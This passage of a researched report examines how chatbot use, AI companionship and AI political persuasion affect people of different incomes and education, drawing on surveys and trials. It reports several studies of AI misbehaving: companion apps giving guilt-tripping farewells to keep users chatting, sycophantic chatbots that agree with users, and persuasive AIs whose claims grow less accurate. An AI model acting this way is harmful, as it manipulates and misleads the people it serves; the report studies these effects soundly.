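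Poorer parents were less comfortable than richer ones with their teenagers using a chatbot to search for information (67% compared with 83%) or for fun (55% compared with 73%). Emotional support was the one use they were clearly more comfortable with. Perhaps parents who can't afford a counsellor see a chatbot as better than nothing, while richer parents compare it with a counsellor. Pew did not ask for reasons, and race may account for some of the difference, since 27% of Black parents were comfortable with this use, compared with 17% of white parents.

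Survey results conflict on whether richer or poorer parents talk more to their children about AI. Pew found that richer parents were more likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots (56% compared with 43%). In the Common Sense Media survey, 60% of children in households with incomes under $50,000 said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely, compared with 50% in households with $100,000 or more.

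Both results could be right. Pew asked parents about conversations of any kind, while Common Sense Media asked children, some as young as nine, about safety. Richer parents may talk about using a chatbot for an essay without mentioning its dangers, or may think they have discussed the dangers when their children don't remember it. Until somebody asks parents and children the same question, it would be a mistake to conclude that poorer children get less guidance about confiding in AI.

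### Mental health advice

A chatbot may be the only help available to people who want a therapist and can't get one. In KFF's poll of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured ones, but uninsured adults are also younger and more often Hispanic.

Age alone can't explain a gap that large. Among adults under 30, 28% had asked AI about mental health, so age would predict a rate of only 28% even if every uninsured adult were under 30. Many uninsured adults are older, and older people asked much less. Age and ethnicity together could still explain more, because young Hispanic adults may have a higher rate than either young adults or Hispanic adults as a whole. The 30% rate among uninsured adults is also imprecise. If a tenth of the people polled were uninsured,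 it comes from about 130 people and could be off by eight points or more in either direction.

Insurance made no difference to how many people asked AI about physical health. We would expect this if uninsured people find it particularly hard to get mental health care, but age could also explain it, because younger adults' greater use of AI is much more pronounced for mental health than for physical health.

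KFF also asked people why they had used AI for health, with physical and mental health combined. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, compared with 19% of all users, and a quarter cited not having a regular provider. The most common major reason among all users was wanting quick information or support (65%), but some of them may have wanted a quick answer because they would have had to wait weeks for an appointment.

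KFF reports that 42% of people who had asked AI about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. The other 58% include people who needed one and people who didn't, and KFF doesn't break the 42% figure down by income.

Poorer adults may turn to other people online more than to AI. In a larger KFF poll of 2,480 adults in May 2026, about three in ten used AI for health information at least monthly, with little difference between income and education groups. But 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media monthly for health advice, compared with 31% of all adults. Over a third of those who used social media for health said a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences. Much of the advice they got came from people, though it may have been worse than a chatbot's.

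If cost was a major reason for a third of those lower-income AI users, as in the earlier poll, about one in ten lower-income adults uses AI for health partly because care is too expensive. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than you would expect from the slogan about the poor and machines.

### Making do and preferring AI

People may turn to AI for company and emotional support because they can't get a therapist or have nobody to talk to. They may also prefer it, perhaps because a chatbot is available at any hour and won't tell their family what they said. Researchers struggle to tell these cases apart with surveys, partly because people's preferences adapt to their options. A man with one friend who rarely calls back might sincerely say that he would rather talk with AI, but he might answer differently if he had six friends.

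The order of events is also unclear. Having few close relationships may lead people to AI, or hours with AI may leave less time for friends. Rainie and Husser measured relationships and AI use at the same time, so their data fit either explanation.

Better evidence would come from following people as their alternatives to chatbots change, which none of these surveys did. If people use chatbots because they can't afford therapy, some should stop when they get insurance that covers it, whereas people who prefer chatbots should barely change their use. The nearest substitute is to ask people what they would choose, as Common Sense Media did, and the children's answers suggest that the poorer ones mostly use chatbots because they lack an option they would prefer. The evidence for adults is weaker. In Elon's survey, 53% of companion users with incomes under $50,000 would rather talk with friends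 or family, compared with 63% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more, and most of the rest in both groups valued the two about equally.

These surveys also mostly describe chatbots that people chose to use. The criticism of machine care is partly about choices that others make for them, such as when a clinic replaces the first appointment with a chatbot, or a care home buys a talking device instead of hiring another worker. If a patient at that clinic told a pollster that she uses AI for her mental health, the results would not distinguish her from someone who had picked it over a therapist. To test this part of the criticism, researchers would have to compare what cheap and expensive clinics, schools and insurance plans offer.

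## What AI companionship does to people with more and fewer alternatives

How much good or harm a chatbot does someone may depend on what it replaces. A widower on a small pension who talks to one most evenings would probably otherwise sit alone, while a lawyer who does the same might otherwise call a friend or see her therapist.

An optimist would predict that people with the fewest alternatives gain most from AI companionship, because their chats don't replace time with other people. Suppose an evening alone gives 0 points of comfort, an evening with a chatbot 3 and an evening with a friend 5. A widower who would otherwise be alone gains 3 points from an evening with the chatbot, while a lawyer who would otherwise see a friend loses 2.

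A pessimist would predict that the same people lose most, because they have nothing to offset dependence or bad advice. The widower has no friend who might notice that he has stopped going out, no therapist who might question a strange belief, and no savings of the kind that might support someone who quit a job with a chatbot's encouragement.

The optimist and the pessimist could both be right, since the widower may be better off on most evenings and still be more likely than the lawyer to come to serious harm. Trials that measure averages over a few weeks can test the optimist's prediction much better than the pessimist's.

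### How the relationship forms and who profits

Many people end up with an AI companion without looking for one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

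Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, studied heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that sells a personal AI companion. Users of both liked replies that seemed personal and emotionally in tune with them, as well as qualities no human has, such as constant availability and endless patience. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and argue that a chatbot's apparent memory lets users believe in a lasting commitment, even a virtual marriage.

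As people grow comfortable, some tell the chatbot things they might tell nobody else. Zhang and colleagues analysed chat histories donated by 237 of their participants. Of the conversations in which users revealed the most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Heavy use also tends to last. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who used it most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using it.

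Companies earn money from these relationships through subscriptions, extra features and advertising. According to Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* (2025), many apps are free at first and charge for romantic content or better conversation. Some users have received unprompted voice messages from their companions that they had to pay to hear. The paper cites a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At three cents, someone who chats for an hour every day brings in about $11 a year, so a company needs its users to talk a lot.

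Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something worth staying for. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time.

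De Freitas and colleagues tested these replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. These participants had only just started using the companion, so the experiment doesn't show how such appeals affect someone who has confided in it for a year and has few people to talk to.

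Companies can also change or withdraw a companion. In February 2023 the maker of Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and some users were so distressed that moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention information. The company later restored the feature for existing users. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many people had grown attached to, and temporarily brought it back after complaints. Users without close friends may lose their main source of comfort when this happens, but nobody appears to have measured whether people with less support took these changes harder.

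### Short-term relief

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that companions reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard.

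The same review describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. That comparison may have favoured the humans, because the pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

These results give the optimist some support. A companion seems to help people who would otherwise watch videos, but it may be a worse option for people who would otherwise text a friend. However, the researchers chose the alternatives, so a direct test of the prediction would have to compare people who actually have little company with people who have plenty.

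The same problem affects trials of chatbots designed for therapy. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 article that such chatbots can produce good results. In a six-week study described in the 2026 review, college students assigned a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who weren't. Comparing an app with no app is right for people who can't get any care, but it would take a comparison with a therapist to show what happens to patients whose clinic or insurer gives them a chatbot instead of one. College students are also a poor guide to people with few alternatives, since most students live among people their own age and can often see a counsellor.

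### Effects over weeks and months

Longer trials are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

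On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could have caused both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it.

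In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether warmer and colder chatbots affect people differently. They adjusted the inner workings of an AI model to produce versions whose manner ranged from distant and formal to eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 UK adults, who had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

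Warmer versions of the chatbot were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment, however, grew over the month, with participants feeling sadder at the end of conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. For 23% of participants, the wish to continue grew while their liking for the chatbot fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers over four weeks and is not a diagnosis.

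Warmth made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social ties, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything but small effects. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the month of emotional conversations may have failed to improve their emotional health rather than harmed it. This second comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

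Warm chatbots also tend to agree with people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI that agreed with them, a neutral AI or an AI that challenged them, and the fourth used no AI. People with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew.

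This harm is small, and it was measured by comparing two kinds of chatbot, so it comes from agreeable replies and not from confiding in AI generally. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They point out that friends and family can supply the honest disagreement that such an AI leaves out. The pessimist worries that a person with no one to disagree with her has only the AI's opinion.

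Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial. Mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

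Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about companions. It does suggest that asking a chatbot can replace small exchanges with other people, such as getting a recipe from a relative. In the two-week group, 8% of those who described how their social lives had changed mentioned asking other people things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Someone with no relative or colleague to ask would not benefit in this way, so the average effect may hide a difference between people with more and fewer alternatives.

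The way the trial selected participants could also matter for class. To join, people had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, a sum that means more to those with low incomes. But people who rely on ChatGPT to do their jobs or to cope at night might refuse it, so the trial probably missed those with the most to lose from stopping.

### People with few friends

The 2025 Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing the two predictions, because it measured how many friends and relatives people could talk to about private matters. People with fewer such confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing. Companionship users who used chatbots more intensively or shared more personal information with them reported even lower wellbeing.

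If people who use AI companions are unhappy, the companionship may not be the cause. Unhappy people may look for a companion, or something else may cause both the unhappiness and the companionship. A woman who loses her job may lose touch with her colleagues, feel worse and start talking to a chatbot in the evenings, even if the chatbot does her no harm.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app, but not for income, employment or health. Poorer companion users have fewer close relationships, and poverty can lower wellbeing by itself. So poverty may explain some of the apparent effect of AI companions.

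The 2026 follow-up doesn't solve this problem. People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But only the second survey measured time with others, so the study can't show whether chatbot use reduced it. When the researchers accounted for later use, chatbot use at the start did not predict lower wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links they found were tiny. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, mostly because many of the others had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who didn't.

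The most important test of the two predictions is whether the link between companionship and wellbeing differs between people with few and many close ties. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that heavy, dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly in people who lack human support. In the 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of such a difference and concluded that any difference is too small to matter, but their main estimate is imprecise. For people with a smaller network than average, the link could plausibly be about a third as strong or twice as strong.

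In the same survey, intensive chatbot use for any purpose was associated with higher wellbeing, and so was having many close ties, but the combined advantage was smaller than the sum of the two. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But it also means that heavy use was more strongly associated with higher wellbeing among people with few friends than among people with many, which fits the optimist's prediction. Choosing between these readings would require an experiment.

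The trial by Fang and colleagues offers a little experimental evidence for the pessimistic view. Among people who already socialised little, those assigned to personal conversations with a chatbot socialised even less by the end. The effect was small, and this was one of many comparisons in the trial, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### What nobody has tested by class

Several of these studies compared effects across groups, but their main analyses did not compare people by income, education, or health insurance status.

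| Study | People | Length | Compared effects by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Gender, age, attachment, earlier chatbot use, loneliness and social contact at the start |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | No personal traits |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | No personal traits |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Daily use, age of ChatGPT account |
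| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 1,131 | One survey | Number of close friends and relatives |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 439 | About a year | No personal traits |

Poorer companion users in Elon University's survey had fewer close relationships, so close relationships are a partial proxy for class. If AI companions helped or harmed isolated people more, poorer users would be affected more. But money also gives people options that friends don't, such as therapy, travel to see family or time off work, and none of these studies measured whether having money changes how chatbots affect people.

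Researchers could test whether the effects of AI companionship depend on people's alternatives. They could offer an AI companion to a random half of a large group, including people on waiting lists for therapy and people who already have a therapist, and follow everyone for a year. To compare income levels, they would need far more people than the existing trials had.

### Whether companion products exploit loneliness

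Muldoon and Parke make the strongest case that companion products harm the people who need company most. They argue that governments have let mental health services and community life run down, leaving people's needs unmet. Companies offer a cheap substitute, but they earn more the longer people use it, so they can profit from the loneliness they promise to cure. Users become attached to a product that cannot need or understand them, and the company can change the product's personality or price at any time. Muldoon and Parke also accuse Replika's maker of aiming advertisements at lonely men and people who suffered childhood trauma.

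The manipulative farewells support the claim about incentives, as does the contrast with Flourish, though Flourish is only one app. But manipulation can also cost a company money. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more likely to want to quit the app and to criticise it to others.

The main reply is that many users report relief. Muldoon and Parke accept that companions can offer cheap, accessible support, that the apps have thousands of positive reviews and that not every user becomes dependent. A defender of these products can say it is unfair to compare them with a good friendship when the user doesn't have one. If talking to Replika makes the widower feel better, it does so whatever the company's motives are.

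Muldoon and Parke argue that relief can itself be the problem, because a companion may give people just enough comfort to cope without changing anything. The harm depends on whether they would otherwise have found something better. Loneliness can push people to join a club or call an old friend, and a chatbot that eases it may weaken that push. Ibrahim and colleagues found a hint of this among 592 people who discussed a personal problem with an AI. Those who got an agreeable one felt less need to talk the problem over with someone close to them. A student who has just moved to a new city may therefore have much more to lose than someone who can barely leave the house.

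Muldoon and Parke's argument is less clearly about class. It implies that cuts in public services hurt people who can't afford private ones, but they don't measure who uses companion apps or who is worse off for using them. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots because they say the companies behind them have different incentives, yet companion users in Elon's survey mostly used ChatGPT. The argument may apply better to teenagers, since those from the poorest homes are twice as likely as those from the richest to use Character.AI, but the article covers only adults.

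### The severe cases

A few users of AI companions have killed themselves. Pang and colleagues recount that a Belgian man did so in 2023 after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot on the Chai app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his family sued the company in October 2024. After interviewing 30 people, Pang and colleagues came to think that AI companions intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in, which would explain why the same product can comfort one person and harm another.

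These cases are a reason to take the pessimist's prediction seriously, but they can't show whether such harm falls more on poorer people. A case becomes public when a family discovers the conversations and decides to sue or speak to a journalist, and families who do this may be richer or poorer than average. These cases also leave out people who were helped, including those who say a chatbot eased their suicidal thoughts.

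Trials can't fill this gap either. If companions led to a death or similar disaster for one user in 10,000 each year, a four-week trial with 2,000 people would have about a 1.5% chance of including at least one case, while 10 million users would suffer about 1,000 a year. To find out how such harm is spread across classes, researchers would need hospital or death records that include each person's income and chatbot use.

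## Whom political persuasion by AI moves

Chatbots that keep people company can also argue with them about elections. One worry is that people with less education will be the easiest to persuade because they know fewer counterarguments. An older model of persuasion makes a less obvious prediction and suggests how chatbots might change the pattern.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The psychologist William McGuire, and later the political scientist John Zaller, divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it, paying attention and understanding it. Then she has to accept it. In its simplest form:

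persuasion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

People who follow politics closely receive more messages but accept a smaller share of them, because they know more counterarguments and can tell when a message conflicts with their side's views. Zaller's model is about political awareness, and education is only a rough stand-in for that. These figures are invented:

| | Least educated | Middle | Most educated |
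|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving an ordinary message | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of accepting it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Persuaded by an ordinary message | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Persuaded if a chatbot raises reception to 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.135 |

An ordinary message, such as a candidate's speech about taxes, moves people with a middling level of education most. The least educated rarely hear the speech, though they would often believe it if they did, and the most educated usually hear it but dismiss it.

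A chatbot might make the same argument much easier to receive, since it can explain what a tax credit is as many times as the user likes. If it raised reception to 0.9 for everyone and left acceptance unchanged, the chance of persuasion would fall steeply with education instead of peaking in the middle, and the least educated would be four times as likely to change their minds as the most educated.

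That prediction depends on acceptance falling with education. Experiments can test this well because researchers pay people to have the conversation, so nearly everyone receives the message. If the invented figures are roughly right, less educated participants' views should shift several times as much as those of more educated participants.

### How far AI moves people

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run before elections in three countries. In the US trial, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then discussed it for three rounds with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again.

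Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults. Each person either talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues for an average of nine minutes or was in a control group whose conversation was not persuasive.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. In the first of two trials, the chatbots argued either that immigrants in the country illegally should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

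| Trial | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 | 2.9 points on a 100-point scale between people who met opposing AIs |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points between people who met opposing AIs |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points between people who met opposing AIs |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | 42,357 | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group |
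| Chen and colleagues, tuition fees | 7,068 | 20.3 percentage points more people in favour, compared with a placebo |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage | 5,920 | 13.6 percentage points more people against a rise, compared with a placebo |

These results are not directly comparable. In the first three rows, the AIs pulled people in opposite directions, so each AI accounts for only about half of the gap. The last two rows count people who ended up on the chatbot's side, including some who had to move only slightly to get there.

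Chatbots shift opinion more than ordinary campaigning does, at least in the short run. In Chen and colleagues' trial, a campaign video raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. For the minimum wage, they used an earlier trial to estimate the effect of a campaign advertisement at about 6 points, less than half the chatbots' effect.

Much of the persuasive effect fades. About a third of the shift in Americans' candidate preferences remained more than a month later, and in the UK, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

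AI moved people less when they already knew a lot about the subject. Lin and colleagues think their American effect was small because most people had already heard so much about Trump. The effect was far larger when they asked 501 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 with no strong view, those the AI urged to vote yes finished 23 points above those it urged to vote no.

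This might lead one to expect larger effects on people who know less about politics, who tend to have less education.

### Whether education made a difference

Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants to find groups that responded differently. They gave it 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, including income and education.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) found that education, gender and race made no detectable difference to how far people moved, according to the summary given to *Nature*'s reviewers in the published peer-review file. Older people moved somewhat less. People more involved in politics also moved less, and people who trusted AI more moved further. Even the most involved and the least trusting moved to some extent. The summary does not mention income.

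The finding about political involvement fits the McGuire and Zaller model, in which politically aware people accept fewer messages, but the finding about education doesn't fit the worked example, in which the least educated moved four times as far.

Education may have opposing effects that cancel out. Educated people tend to be more involved in politics, which should make them harder to persuade. But NORC's survey found that better-off people trust information from AI more. If trust in AI matters as much as the trials suggest, poorer people's scepticism may protect them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

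Hackenburg and colleagues' British sample was not representative of the UK population, so the researchers reweighted the results to match it by age, sex and education. The results barely changed. This is evidence against large differences by education if the sample contained far more graduates than the population does. For example, if graduates moved 4 points and everyone else 16, and graduates made up 60% of the sample but 40% of the population, reweighting would raise the average from 8.8 points to 11.2. If the sample's education mix was already close to the population's, reweighting would change little however much the groups differed.

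The other clue is that personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models information about the person they were talking to, such as her age, her party or her reasons for her views, and this added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. They point out that tailoring works only if people respond differently to the same message, so a small gain suggests that people respond fairly alike. In earlier work, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear one.

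But this is weaker evidence about class than it seems. Tailoring helps when different people need different arguments, but not when some people are easier to persuade with any argument. If every message moved less educated people by 16 points and graduates by 4, choosing between messages would gain nothing, yet the effect on less educated people would still be four times as large. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute whether groups respond differently to the same message at all.

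Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments on human persuasion in which new information shifted people's political attitudes in the direction of the information, largely regardless of their demographics or starting beliefs. If AI persuades in the same way, it is unsurprising that Lin and colleagues found no education effect in their trials.

Chen and colleagues' trials can't show whether AI political persuasion affects social classes differently. In the first trial, they adjusted for background traits including age, sex, race, party and ideology, but not education or income.

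### Encouraging people to vote

A campaign can also win by getting its supporters to vote or its opponents to stay home. Lin and colleagues told the American AIs to encourage people who already supported their candidate to vote, and to discourage those who didn't from voting.

The encouragement to vote had a small effect. Among people who weren't already certain to vote, talking to their own side's AI instead of the other side's raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 5 points on a 100-point scale for Harris supporters and 4 points for Trump supporters. The difference was less than a point among those already certain to vote. The discouragement had no detectable effect on either candidate's supporters.

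Poorer and less educated Americans are less likely to vote, so more of them could be encouraged to do so. If the encouragement works equally well on everyone who isn't certain to vote, it would raise turnout most among these underrepresented groups. Lin and colleagues did not test this by class, and the pattern was less consistent in Canada and Poland. They also measured only what people said they would do. To avoid influencing the American election, they told participants the study's purpose before it took place, so nobody knows whether any of them voted differently.

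### Why a difference could go unnoticed

Showing that an effect differs between two groups takes far more participants than showing that it exists. In Canada, the two experimental groups finished 10.0 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 to 12.6, a margin of about 2.5 points either way. If half of the participants had a degree and half didn't, the margin on the difference in the effect between the halves would be twice as wide, about 5 points either way.

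The trial would have detected a gradient as steep as the one in the worked example. With an average of 10 points and a four-to-one ratio, less educated people would have moved 16 points and more educated people 4, a gap of 12. But if the true figures were 11.5 and 8.5, the trial would probably have missed the gap of 3. A causal forest makes a gap that small harder to detect, because it looks for patterns in one part of the sample and checks them in another, so each step has fewer people.

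As a rule of thumb, if an effect differs between two equal-sized groups by half the average effect, detecting that difference takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. Lin and colleagues' trials are therefore good evidence against large differences by education but weak evidence against small ones. A trial the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' could detect much smaller differences.

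All of these trials recruited people online, mostly from panels whose members take surveys for money. A panel member who left school at 16 is probably more comfortable reading and typing on a screen than most people who left school at that age. In Chen and colleagues' first trial, the typical participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614, which is a lot of reading for someone who struggles with it. If the least educated people who join panels are unusually good readers, the trials will understate any difference in how far AI persuades the least educated people and graduates.

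It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results. People who read poorly might be easier to persuade because they know less about politics, or harder to persuade because they don't finish the messages. The McGuire and Zaller model allows for either.

Testing many traits creates the opposite problem of finding differences that aren't there. If 19 unrelated traits had no effect, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still give a 62% chance of finding at least one apparently significant effect. One of *Nature*'s reviewers complained about the number of tests in the paper, and Lin and colleagues added a statistical correction to many of their results. They also labelled the causal forest analysis exploratory because they had not planned it in advance. So neither the finding that older people moved less nor the finding that education made no difference is firm enough to rely on heavily.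 The results for trust in AI and political involvement are a little firmer because they were consistent across the experiments.

### Labels and warnings

Governments could require campaigns to say when a message comes from an AI. This would help less educated people most if they were less likely to recognise AI messages without being told.

Labeling a political message as AI-written probably wouldn't change how persuasive it is. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested labels that named an AI or a human as the author of a political message, and found that the labels made no significant difference to persuasion at any level of education. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study changed their minds even though they knew that they were talking to an AI and, as Nature Asia reports, that it would try to persuade them.

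A label might still be worth having, since people may want to know who or what is addressing them, but it doesn't seem to protect anyone, whatever their class.

Warnings about bias work better than labels. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people that a chatbot was politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28%, which would reduce a 10-point shift to about 7. The warning gives people a reason to doubt the argument, whereas a label only identifies its source. But a warning also makes people doubt a biased chatbot's true statements along with its false ones.

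The findings about warnings and trust both suggest that people are persuaded less when they doubt the source. The Talk2AI study also found that trust mattered, as did need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. People with more education tend to score higher on need for cognition, so class could also matter indirectly through this trait, even if education itself shows no effect.

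### Choosing to talk to a political chatbot

Researchers paid people in the trials to talk to a chatbot, so the trials can show which classes a conversation moves but not which classes would choose to have one. Outside a trial, a campaign must first get people to talk to its chatbot. Lin and colleagues call this a major challenge, particularly with the other side's supporters, who moved most in their trials. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose a long political discussion with an AI, because most people give politics little attention.

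If education makes no difference to whether people accept a message they receive, differences in persuasion between education groups depend only on who talks to the chatbot. Suppose 35% of people at every level of education accept a message they receive. With the ordinary reception figures from the worked example, the message would persuade 7% of the least educated, about 18% of the middle group and 28% of the most educated. A chatbot that everybody talked to would persuade about 32% of each group. A chatbot that mostly attracted educated people would again persuade them most.

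Even with the original acceptance figures, differences in who starts these conversations could cancel out the education gap in how many people are persuaded. The least educated were four times as likely to be persuaded once they were talking, so the most educated would have to be four times as likely to start. Graduates are only about one and a half times as likely to use AI in general as people with a high school education or less. But people who seek out a political discussion are a small and unusual part of either group, and graduates' lead there could be much larger.

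A campaign's own chatbot would probably attract people already interested in politics, who tend to be better educated and were harder to move in the trials. An ordinary chatbot might reach a wider range of people, because politics can come up while they use it for something else. Elon University's figures imply that about 3% of internet-using adults are companion users who have used AI to think about their vote, not counting other chatbot users who did the same.

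At that scale, the effect on an election would be small. The American AIs raised the share of people intending to vote for their candidate by about 2 percentage points at most. If 3% of voters had such a conversation, and every chatbot argued for the same candidate, that candidate's share of the vote would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. Ordinary chatbots don't normally argue for a candidate, so the real effect is probably smaller. The effect could grow quickly if far more people began asking chatbots how to vote.

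AI can also persuade people who never choose to talk to it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved participants by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation with it did. Such messages can turn up in anyone's social media feed, but reception matters here too, since not everyone will read them. A medium can also change votes without making any political argument, as commercial television seems to have done in Italy. None of these trials would detect that kind of influence.

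### Persuasion towards the truth

Persuasion isn't always harmful. One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper suggested that AI could make accurate information easier to get for voters who don't follow politics closely. Someone with little time for the news, for example, might learn something from a chatbot that explains what a candidate plans to do.

Lin and colleagues' AIs persuaded mostly by politely giving relevant facts and evidence. When the researchers told the AIs not to use them, the gap in candidate preferences between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In an earlier study by Costello and colleagues, talking with an AI that presented evidence durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, by about as much as the Canadian and Polish AIs shifted candidate preferences.

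The benefit depends on the AI's claims being accurate. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, 81% of them were, but the settings that made an AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, while the most persuasive combination of settings produced an average of 22.5, 30% of them inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive AI would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, along with many more true ones.

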